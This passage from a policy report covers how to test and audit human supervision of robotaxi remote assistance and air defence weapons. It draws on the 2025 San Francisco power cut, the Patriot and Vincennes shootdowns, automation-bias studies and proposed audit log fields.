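| Zoox | 333 at worst | Several US centres |

Waymo treats its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, but its published figures imply about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty. The number of vehicles on the road per agent is lower, because some of the fleet is always parked or charging.

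All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help. Waymo argues that the raw number would be misleading because its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. Publishing more data would address this concern. A regulator could ask for the number of requests per thousand miles, the share that a person answered before the car had resolved them, and the share in which the answer changed what the car did. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This shows that the mix of requests changed, but not that vehicles needed less help overall.

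Waymo says the average time between a request and the advice is "a matter of seconds". None of the letters includes a figure for the slowest answers, such as the time within which 99% of requests are answered, although slow answers can leave a vehicle standing in the road.

### Testing the link

Delay matters most in remote driving. Suppose the picture takes 300 milliseconds to reach the driver, the driver takes a second to react, and the command takes 100 milliseconds to return. The car travels about 6 metres before it starts to brake at 10 mph, and about 19 metres at 30 mph. Markey's office cites research suggesting that even a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous.

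A tester can add delay to the connection in steps while remote drivers steer around obstacles on a closed course, and find the delay at which they start to hit things. The system should refuse to hand over control when the delay is longer than that. Tesla says its cars check the quality of the connection before they accept commands, so the tester should also degrade the connection after the car has started moving.

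In remote assistance, the time the person takes to answer matters far more than the delay on the link. An extra 100 milliseconds to reach an agent in the Philippines is trivial if the agent takes five seconds to answer, because a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 25 metres in that time. Tests should therefore change the scene between the request and the answer, for example by moving a dummy cyclist into the suggested path. The car should then wait or reject the suggestion, as Waymo and Zoox say theirs do.

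A frozen video feed may be more dangerous than a blank one, because an empty street looks the same whether the video is live or ten seconds old. Testers should freeze the feed without warning and record whether the system flags the freeze and how long the remote supervisor takes to notice.

### Testing what the person sees and advises

California requires companies to describe the data they share with remote assistants and how it helps them understand the situation. A tester can check this description by stopping the feed at random moments and asking the assistant where the nearest pedestrian is, what colour the signal shows and what the vehicle will do next. The trials should include rain, low sun, a dirty lens and a weak mobile signal. If assistants do badly on the live feed but well on a full-quality recording of the same scene, the problem is the picture quality, and more training will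 not fix it.

A remote assistant with a good video feed can still be wrong. In the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign. According to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a bus with its sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The office asks whether a slow connection was to blame. A delay seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a stop sign rarely changes position within a fraction of a second.

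The case does more to undermine another assurance, in which all seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle can compare a suggested path with its own sensor data and reject one that would hit a cyclist. But when it requests help because its software has low confidence in its own reading of the scene, it is much less able to check the answer.

A test should therefore score the person and the vehicle separately. To score the person, testers can mix recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' ordinary work, as with the planted errors used to test operators of other systems. To score the vehicle, they can send it deliberately wrong advice on a closed course and count how often it complies. Suppose assistants are wrong in 2% of cases, both when they suggest paths and when they answer questions about signs and signals, and the vehicle rejects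 95% of the bad paths but only 10% of the wrong answers. Bad paths then get through in 0.1% of cases and wrong answers in 1.8%, a difference that an average over both would hide.

The same test could help settle the dispute over foreign staff. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk. Waymo replies that it trains them in local US road rules and that a specialist team in the United States handles the most complex tasks. If staff in both countries judged the same few hundred American scenes, regulators would know whether having an American licence makes a difference.

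Waymo and May Mobility already have most of what they need to measure how often their remote agents give wrong answers. Waymo trains its agents on playbacks of real events and scores them on correctness and handling time, and May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations. But neither company's letter gives an error rate. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that its policies and practices followed an industry best practice, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. Testers should also compare error rates in quiet and busy periods, because agents under pressure to answer quickly may look less carefully.

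### When nobody answers

Aurora's rule is that a remote supervisor's failure to answer should not affect the safety of the lorry, which would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox describe similar behaviour when a vehicle loses its connection.

Testers can check how a driverless vehicle behaves without its remote supervisor by leaving its requests unanswered and by cutting the link before a request, while the vehicle waits for an answer, and halfway through a manoeuvre the supervisor has approved. They should do so at junctions, on tram tracks and beside a fire station as well as on wide roads with a hard shoulder. Stopping without hitting anything is only part of the test, so testers also need to record where the vehicle stopped, how long it blocked the lane and whether an ambulance could have got past.

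California now collects some of this information from vehicles in service. Companies must report each "vehicle immobilization", in which a driverless vehicle stops in an active lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the report must state how many minutes the stop lasted, whether the vehicle blocked emergency services, and whether other vehicles from the same company stopped at the same time. The definition appears to exclude a vehicle that waits twenty minutes for advice and then drives off by itself, so an auditor should ask for those cases too.

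### How many people a fleet needs

Suppose 100 vehicles each need help once an hour, for one minute on average. Together they need 100 minutes of help an hour, enough to keep 100 / 60 = 1.67 operators constantly busy. Two operators could in principle do the work, but requests arrive at random, so vehicles would often have to wait.

The standard way to calculate the waiting is the Erlang C formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges. If A is the average number of busy operators and N is the number on duty, the chance that a request has to wait is:

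P(wait) = W / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + W), where W = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A)

With A = 1.67 and N = 3, W is 1.74 and the other terms add up to 4.06, so the chance of waiting is 1.74 / 5.79, or about 30%.

| Operators | Chance of waiting | Average wait for those who wait | Chance of waiting over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 180 seconds | 64% |
| 3 | 30% | 45 seconds | 15% |
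| 4 | 10% | 26 seconds | 3% |
| 5 | 3% | 18 seconds | 0.6% |

A company that promised to answer 99% of requests within 30 seconds would need five operators, three times as many as the average workload would keep busy. Larger fleets need proportionally fewer spare operators because random peaks in requests partly cancel out. At the same hypothetical request rate, 3,000 vehicles would keep 50 operators busy on average, and with 70 on duty, well under 1% of requests would have to wait.

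The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate, that any operator can take any request, and that one vehicle's delay does not cause another's. These assumptions are reasonable in normal operation but fail when a single event stops many vehicles.

If a power cut made 50 of the 100 vehicles request help at once, three operators taking a minute per request would reach the last vehicle after 16 minutes, and the average wait would be nearly eight minutes. Under Erlang C, the chance of a 16-minute wait with this staffing is less than one in a billion. Even without a burst, three operators can answer only 180 one-minute requests an hour, so the queue keeps growing if each vehicle requests help more than 1.8 times an hour.

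### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person first. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" of requests created a backlog and delayed the answers. Waymo then paused the service.

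The city's account is much worse. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a San Francisco County Transportation Authority report on a March 2026 hearing. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo apologised, but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many staff it had for each vehicle.

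The two accounts are compatible, since a fleet can cross thousands of junctions and still stall at many others. Ordinary staffing could not have handled a simultaneous surge. Two months later, 70 agents were on duty. If 1,500 cars had each requested a minute of help at once, that many agents would have needed more than 21 minutes to answer them all.

Several of the formula's assumptions failed at once. The requests had a common cause, the power cut, which also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Connections therefore became less reliable as demand rose. Some robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that staff may then have to free cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency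 services, so the people best placed to report a blocked fire engine also had to wait.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction matters for testing because a single car could have handled a dark junction perfectly in a track test.

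A better test would overload the control room. Simulated vehicles could send requests at ten or twenty times the normal rate while the tester removes part of the network capacity and calls the emergency line. The tester would record the slowest response times, how long staff took to pick up the phone, and how long managers took to notice the common cause and stop sending out cars. Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis, call in more people or move sessions to another centre. The test would show whether it takes these steps early enough.

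Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they cross junctions with dark signals more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes a human check that the company had introduced "out of an abundance of caution". Waymo therefore needs evidence that its cars handle dark signals correctly without the check. An earthquake or flood could also produce a surge of requests about quite different problems.

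### Whether safety depends on the remote person

Missy Cummings, who studies automation at George Mason University, argues that the power cut shows the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). On this view, remote help has limits, and companies should not decide alone how much of it is enough. California's rules, which came four months later, only partly address this because they let each company set the number of staff and the acceptable delay.

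The operators reply that their vehicles do not depend on a remote person for immediate safety. Waymo says its cars avoid collisions by themselves and do not request help for that purpose, and Zoox says its staff do not have to respond in real time to prevent a collision. For remote assistance, this is a strong answer to concerns about millisecond delays. Markey's office counters that a car which pulls over when it loses its link must be relying on that link. But a car can stop as a precaution, and regulators should want cars to be able to stop safely.

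The reply does not cover the ambulance or the school bus. In San Francisco, stopped cars caused the harm, and they stayed there partly because nobody had answered. With the school bus, someone gave a wrong answer and the car acted on it. A company that relies on this argument in its safety case should therefore have to show that its vehicles stop where they do little harm, that someone can clear them quickly when hundreds stop at once, and that they seldom act on wrong advice.

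## Testing human judgement in weapon engagements

A driverless car can usually stop if its control room doesn't answer, but an air defence battery has no equally safe option. Holding fire may let a missile through and firing may kill a friendly pilot, so a test of the crew has to count both mistakes.

### From simulation to ordinary units

The US military tests weapons in stages. In developmental testing, the programme office and the manufacturer check whether the weapon meets its specification and fix it if it does not. In operational testing, an independent military agency checks whether ordinary troops can do their job with it in realistic conditions. By law, a major weapon must undergo operational testing before mass production. The table lists suggested measures of the crew's performance at each stage.

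| Stage | Who operates the weapon | What to measure about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | Nobody; software plays both sides | Which situations leave too little time for a veto |
| Simulator with real consoles | Experienced operators, early in the design | Whether they can predict what the weapon will do next |
| Developmental trials | Engineers and specialist crews | Whether the stop command works in every mode, and how fast |
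| Limited user test | Soldiers, before the design is final | Whether they catch planted errors |
| Operational test | An ordinary unit with production equipment | Whether supervision holds up with tired crews, confusing orders and bad links |

The stages overlap in practice. The Army began a limited user test of new Patriot software at White Sands Missile Range in May 2012 and finished the repeat tests in January 2013, according to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Developmental flight tests took place in the same financial year. To test a whole Patriot battalion, the Army also needs simulators that present the real equipment with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

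The main guidance on the later stages is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended outcomes. Testers can plant errors to measure directly whether users recognise them and react in time.

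But the manual sets no pass marks for these measures, and some of them miss problems with the operator. It describes workload as how much work the system can handle, which would not reveal an overloaded operator. It also calls for evaluating "confidence between the user and the DoD system", without separating justified from unjustified confidence. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures mature, so it has no procedure for a language model that proposes targets.

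A better goal is calibrated trust, in which operators trust the system as much as its performance deserves. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), recommends assessing calibrated trust before troops receive a weapon. The Department of Defense's guidebook for developmental testers, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), lists it as a critical area.

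The crew should take part long before the operational test. The Pentagon has traditionally built a prototype before training the operators. Sparrow and colleagues, also at IDA, think this is unlikely to work for autonomous systems, because performance depends on the details of how and when people and machines interact. They also warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment. A tester could therefore show several batteries the same misidentification at once and see whether the first crew to notice it warns the others.

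Some weapons are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. Porter and colleagues suggest treating these like junior doctors. Troops would use only the least risky functions, under supervision, while the system recorded what it would have done with the riskier ones. An air defence crew could work in semi-automatic mode while the software logged every shot it would have fired in automatic mode. The log would show where the software's choices differed from the crew's, but not whether the crew would have stopped the software's shots in time.

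### Cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and end its contractor support. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 by the letter's count, or from 251 to 152 according to POGO (2026), a watchdog group.

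The remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), they believe this makes weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The order also ended IDA's support for DOT&E, which had included managing its test data, and staff lost access to the data for about two months. Losing IDA's support is especially awkward for tests of supervision, because IDA did much of the work on how to run them.

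Fast-track programmes receive even less oversight. As of February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid some operational testing.

*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon defends the cuts as a way to save money. In his memorandum, Hegseth put the saving at more than $300 million a year, and GAO accepts that the changes streamlined some processes. But by May 2026 the department had not given Congress the legally required analysis of the cuts' effects.

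On 30 July 2026, DOT&E also removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The department called this a security measure, but POGO found that the files were still on the same website on 17 August. The reports were among the few public accounts of how weapons performed with real crews. Congress may restore access, since the 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on the availability of the reports.

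### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. In another incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their display showing an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight at them. The battery queried the aircraft by radio and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power. The battery was in semi-automatic mode, so it could not fire without approval. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

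The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of who was flying where. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

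The second shootdown, on 2 April, happened in automatic mode. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) explains that a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens, which left the crew only seconds to respond. The launchers were on standby, so they could not fire. An officer ordered the crew to bring them to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a Navy F/A-18.

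The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated the incidents. It concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and the Army could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" to the Board, which was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

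The Board also found that the Army had set up Patriot for heavy missile attacks that never came. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Patriot's two shootdowns of coalition aircraft amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 ordinary friendly flights would have a 95% chance of producing no shootdowns, so testers need to create misidentifications deliberately.

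Giving the operators a greater role would not have been enough. A crew approved the Tornado engagement, but it had little information beyond what the software showed and had learned to trust the software. The crew in the F/A-18 engagement needed to understand what its battery would do when the launchers became ready.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew made the error even though the ship's computer had the right data.

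The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which the Iranian military also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation for the Navy examined recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, which showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But a crew member reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably because his equipment was still querying the area around the airport. Others called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that it could not receive.

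The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty blamed stress and an unconscious tendency to distort the data to fit the attack the crew expected.

The displays were correct but hard to use. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Aegis had also changed the aircraft's track number. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway suggested that the captain may have asked about the old number, which by then belonged to a different aircraft that really was descending.

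The commander of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, watched the same airliner and judged that it was no threat. Testers should therefore put many crews through the same scenario, since one crew's result may depend more on that crew than on the display.

People also misidentify aircraft when much less automation is involved. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es by mistake. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a crewed fighter was probably responsible. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026. The Pentagon now uses the term "incorrect targeting" for friendly fire, which matters for anyone collecting past cases.

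### Experiments on following a machine's advice

The Patriot crew's mistake in shooting down the Tornado is an example of automation bias. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, discussed the Patriot shootdowns in a 2004 paper on automation bias. She argued against high levels of automation for time-critical military decisions, because the software cannot be perfectly reliable and operators tend to stop looking for evidence that contradicts its output.

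In a related experiment, published in 2007, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight to new targets. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Those supervising 16 performed significantly worse and were significantly less aware of the situation. Performance also fell when people were busy more than about 70% of the time. The experiment measured workload rather than automation bias, but an operator with no time to check the software's advice can only accept or reject it blindly.

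In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries, to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants then received advice, described as coming from a person or from an AI system, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most.

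This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators more likely to defer to it. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, whereas a Patriot operator has months of training and may be the missile's target. A tester should record how much each operator knows about the system and check whether real crews show the same pattern.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed people images of enemies and civilians, each for less than a second, and asked them to identify one and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice carried no information. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. People had reason to doubt what they saw so briefly, so the study probably overstates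 how often they would give up a well-founded judgement.

### A test for an air defence crew

Suppose testers evaluate crews operating a battery in automatic mode. They choose 60 crews at random from ordinary units and give each a four-hour shift at real consoles. A simulator feeds each crew about 200 tracks, most of them uneventful to match real Patriot duty, which an Army general once described to Hawley as nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Most crews get five misidentified tracks and a few get none, so no crew can be sure an error is coming. The test's numbers, here and below, are invented.

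| What is really there | What the crew sees or hears | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly jet with a failed identification reply | Hostile anti-radiation missile | Stop the engagement |
| Nothing; radar interference | Hostile ballistic missile | Stop the engagement |
| Airliner that is late, off its route and silent | Hostile aircraft | Stop the engagement |
| Climbing airliner | Correct civilian label, but a colleague reports a descending fighter | Do not engage |
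| Hostile drone on an airline route | Hostile drone | Allow the engagement |
| Ordinary hostile missile | Hostile missile | Allow the engagement |

The climbing airliner scenario tests whether the crew can avoid acting on its own mistake, which the Vincennes crew failed to do. The scenario with a drone on an airline route identifies operators who veto engaging anything that looks civilian.

Testers also vary the size of the raid, from one hostile track to 16, and the quality of the data link. Some crews get the full picture from other radars, some get it ten seconds late, some have only a voice radio, and some have nothing. In one episode, a superior orders the launchers from standby to ready. The tester freezes the screen and asks the crew what the battery will do next. If the battery is in automatic mode and the crew expects it to wait, they have misunderstood the system in the same way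 as the crew that shot down the F/A-18.

For each engagement, the testers record:

- whether the crew stopped a wrong engagement before the last useful moment;
- whether it vetoed a right one, and what the missile would then have hit;
- how long it took to decide, counted from when the first clue appeared;
- what reason it gave.

Raid size is likely to matter most. If a crew has 45 seconds before its last chance to intervene and needs nine seconds to judge each track, it can judge five. In a raid of 16, the other 11 engagements go ahead without anyone considering them.

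| Tracks in the raid | Wrong engagements stopped in time | Right engagements vetoed | Time within which crews made 90% of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 3% | 15 seconds |
| 4 | 84% | 4% | 38 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 4% | Past the deadline |
| 16 | 25% | 1% | Past the deadline |

These crews stopped 64% of wrong engagements on average, but far fewer in large raids. Wrongful vetoes were rare in the largest raids because the crews had almost stopped intervening, so the low rate is not evidence of good judgement. If the pass mark was 90% of wrong engagements stopped, the battery passes only against single tracks. The programme should then either improve the display or admit that in larger raids the control lies in the design and the firing criteria.

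When a crew fails, the testers need to find out why. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes slowing fast systems down in simulation so that people can work through each decision, because they cannot simply speed up careful deliberation. If crews get a scenario right at quarter speed but wrong at full speed, they need more time or fewer tracks. If they get it wrong at both speeds, the fault probably lies in the information or the training. Repeating the scenario with a perfect data link helps separate those two causes.

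The testers should also run the scenarios with the software alone and with a crew that gets no recommendations. They need some live flights, with the missiles disabled, to check that the simulator's tracks resemble real ones.

### Why approvals and seconds prove little

Armed forces can easily count how often operators approve an engagement and how long they take. Neither figure shows judgement by itself.

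Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 engagements and 20 are wrong. A perfect operator approves 980, or 98%. An operator who rejects 20 at random also approves 98%, but on average stops fewer than one of the wrong engagements. Even a 100% approval rate is suspicious only if some of the proposed engagements were wrong.

Decision times are also hard to interpret. A pilot may approve a strike in two seconds after studying the target for an hour. Another operator may take two minutes because the link is slow or a superior is not answering. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and the captain of the Vincennes had more than three, and both made the wrong decision.

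A very short approval time can still be evidence that the operator did not exercise judgement. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account. If the report is accurate, the officers had no time to examine the other evidence. A tester can apply the same reasoning to any weapon by measuring how long it takes just to read the relevant information. An operator who approves an engagement in less time cannot have based the decision on that information, unless they had already seen it.

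Testers can look for evidence of judgement by showing operators pairs of nearly identical cases. For example, an aircraft might be climbing along an airline route in one case, but have left the route and be diving at the ship in the other. An operator who makes the same decision in both cases, in the same number of seconds, is probably not using the information about the aircraft's flight path.

### What a test cannot reproduce

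Crews in a simulator know that no missile will hit them. Testers can expose them to noise, heat and sleep loss, and can measure their heart rates, but cannot ethically make them believe they are about to die. In combat, mistakenly vetoing an engagement may get the crew killed, a risk they don't face in a test. Trials therefore probably overstate how willing operators would be to stop an engagement in combat.

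Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised fire, which wounded two Rangers. He argues that people must keep making lethal decisions in ground combat because machines compute but do not judge. His case only partly supports this, since he accepts that software that flagged contradictions might have helped. A test can present several sources that agree but are all wrong, though it cannot reproduce twenty hours of combat.

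Enemy deception is hard to stage in a test because real enemies adapt. A team playing the enemy can send a missile along an airline route, but it cannot know what an opponent will invent after months of watching the weapon in use. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would have DOT&E ensure that autonomous weapons work against "adaptive adversaries". Porter and colleagues suggest measuring how fast opponents find ways to exploit a system and how fast the side using it can respond. This is more realistic than testing against a fixed list of tricks, but it requires repeated trials and a well-staffed test office.

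Civilians can also behave in ways that no test designer expects. Testers can include an airliner that leaves late or does not answer its radio, because that has happened before. But they cannot reliably estimate how often stranger behaviour will occur, so the share of unusual tracks in a trial does not represent the share in a war. When a programme reports its results, it should list the behaviours it tested and avoid giving a single figure for "civilian safety".

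### The drone killings reported from Ukraine

With some autonomous weapons, there is already no human judgement to test at the moment of attack. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) summarises 2026 reports of two lethal cases from the war in Ukraine.

The first attack took place near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Ten drones hit a field and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI identified the targets and that "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. According to this account, people chose the area and launched the drones, but nobody approved the individual targets. The account comes largely from a manufacturer, and it leaves unclear how people checked that the area held only enemy soldiers and whether anyone could have called the drones back.

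In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is fair, but nothing in the account shows that the software chose to attack the civilians, who seem to have died because the drone could not fly over a building. People had decided to send an experimental weapon, which they had no way to stop, to blow up fuel tanks near where civilians were sheltering.

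For such weapons, testers have to assess the people who plan the attack. They could give planners a target area, a flight time and recent surveillance, and ask them to predict who will be there when the drone arrives and what it will hit if it misses its target. They could compare these predictions with what happens in simulated or instrumented trials. Planners who predict badly lack the information they need to judge the attack, however long they spend approving it.

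## Auditing supervision once the system is in use

An audit uses records from service to check whether a supervision claim that held in testing still holds. These records can show how people supervise in conditions that no trial can reproduce. An audit is possible only if someone decided in advance what the system would record, because an auditor can't recover what a screen showed if nobody logged it.

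### The audit in order

1. **Fix the claim.** Before seeing any data, the auditor writes down who supervises which function, what that person must achieve and how often they may fail. "Drivers stay engaged" might become "on 99% of trips, drivers never look away for more than ten seconds in any 30".
2. **Secure the records.** The auditor takes a complete copy before the company or unit selects anything, and notes gaps, clock errors and overwritten files.
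3. **Sample ordinary operation as well as incidents.** The auditor, not the operator of the system, picks trips or shifts at random.
4. **Reconstruct what the supervisor could see and do.** For each episode, the auditor rebuilds the display second by second and works out the last moment at which intervention could have helped.
5. **Compare the episode with the approved conditions.** These include the software version, area, weather, workload and training that the approval or safety case assumed.
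6. **Require a remedy and test it.** The organisation states what the change should improve and by how much, and the auditor measures it again.

Auditors can be misled if they sample only incidents. Suppose operators approved the engagement within three seconds in eight out of ten friendly-fire incidents. If they usually take much longer, haste probably contributed. If they approve 80% of all engagements that quickly, haste does not explain why these ten went wrong, but the whole unit may be approving engagements too quickly.

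A random sample of 300 ordinary episodes has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a fault that occurs in 1% of such episodes. The auditor should also examine extra episodes from the busiest hours and the ends of long shifts, and report them separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.

The remedy for a supervision failure depends on whether it happened under the approved conditions. If it did, the original claim was wrong and the approval needs to be reviewed. If it did not, the organisation has to enforce its limits.

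### What the log has to contain

SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out that when no human is driving, the automated driving system may be the only source of information about a crash. The standard defines a common format and a minimum set of data for analysing how the system performed. An audit of supervision also needs a record of the person's part in the event. The table lists suggested minimum fields.

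| Field | Vehicle | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Software version, active feature, approved operating limits | Software version, mode, engagement criteria, area and time limits |
| Supervisor | Driver or remote operator, time on task, other vehicles in their care | Operator and commander, time on duty, other tracks awaiting a decision |
| Machine's view | Objects detected, their labels and changes of label | Tracks, labels, changes of label, identification replies |
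| Person's view | Alerts and images, with the time each appeared | Screen contents, with the time each item appeared and the age of its data |
| Person's actions | Gaze direction, hands, pedals, answers to requests | Screens opened, buttons pressed, voice orders |
| Machine's actions | Steering, braking, handovers, stops, later movements | Launcher state, launch, abort, point of impact |
| Outcome | Crashes, near misses, blocked roads, needless interventions | Hits, misses, wrong engagements, wrong vetoes |
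| Integrity | Clock accuracy, missing data, any later edits | Clock accuracy, missing data, any later edits |

The time information appeared to the operator matters more than the time the machine produced it. The two can differ by many seconds if a link is slow or the operator has another task open.

Recording all this creates privacy and security problems, but they do not justify recording only that someone pressed a button. A camera that films a driver's face for a whole journey is intrusive, and an enemy who captures a weapon's log could learn how to deceive the weapon. A carmaker can reduce the intrusion by storing gaze direction and deleting the video unless there is an incident. A military can encrypt its logs and move them off the weapon when a communications link is available.

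### An approval with no time for a decision

Suppose a battery in semi-automatic mode produces this summary after an engagement: "Track 417 recommended at 14:02:10, approved by operator at 14:02:31." The operator seems to have had 21 seconds, but the full log, also invented, leads to a different conclusion.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10.0 | Software labels track 417 hostile and recommends engaging it |
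| 14:02:12.4 | Operator opens track 388 |
| 14:02:28.1 | Operator approves the engagement of track 388 |
| 14:02:28.8 | Track 417 appears on the operator's screen |
| 14:02:29.6 | Identification data for track 417 finish loading |
| 14:02:31.0 | Operator approves the engagement of track 417 |
| 14:02:31.4 | Battery launches an interceptor |

The operator approved the engagement 2.2 seconds after track 417 appeared on the screen and only 1.4 seconds after its identification data appeared. If the fastest operators in trials needed six seconds to read that data, the approval cannot have been based on it. The engagement would still pass an audit that checks only whether a human approved it.

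The auditor should look for other explanations before blaming the operator. A colleague may have described track 417 over the voice link while the operator worked on track 388. The log needs to include voice orders for this reason. The software may have held the track back until the operator was free, in which case the fault would be in the design or staffing.

Clock errors could hide the problem. Both important times here come from the console's clock, so a difference between that clock and the radar's would not matter. If the display time came from the radar computer instead, a four-second difference between the clocks could make 2.2 seconds look like 6.2. The event recorder that Regulation 157 originally specified would be too coarse for this analysis.

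Once the auditor knows the minimum reading time, a program can search months of logs for approvals made in less time. A few may have innocent explanations, but if a third of all approvals are too fast, the unit is not exercising the judgement its approval depends on.

### Data storage for automated driving

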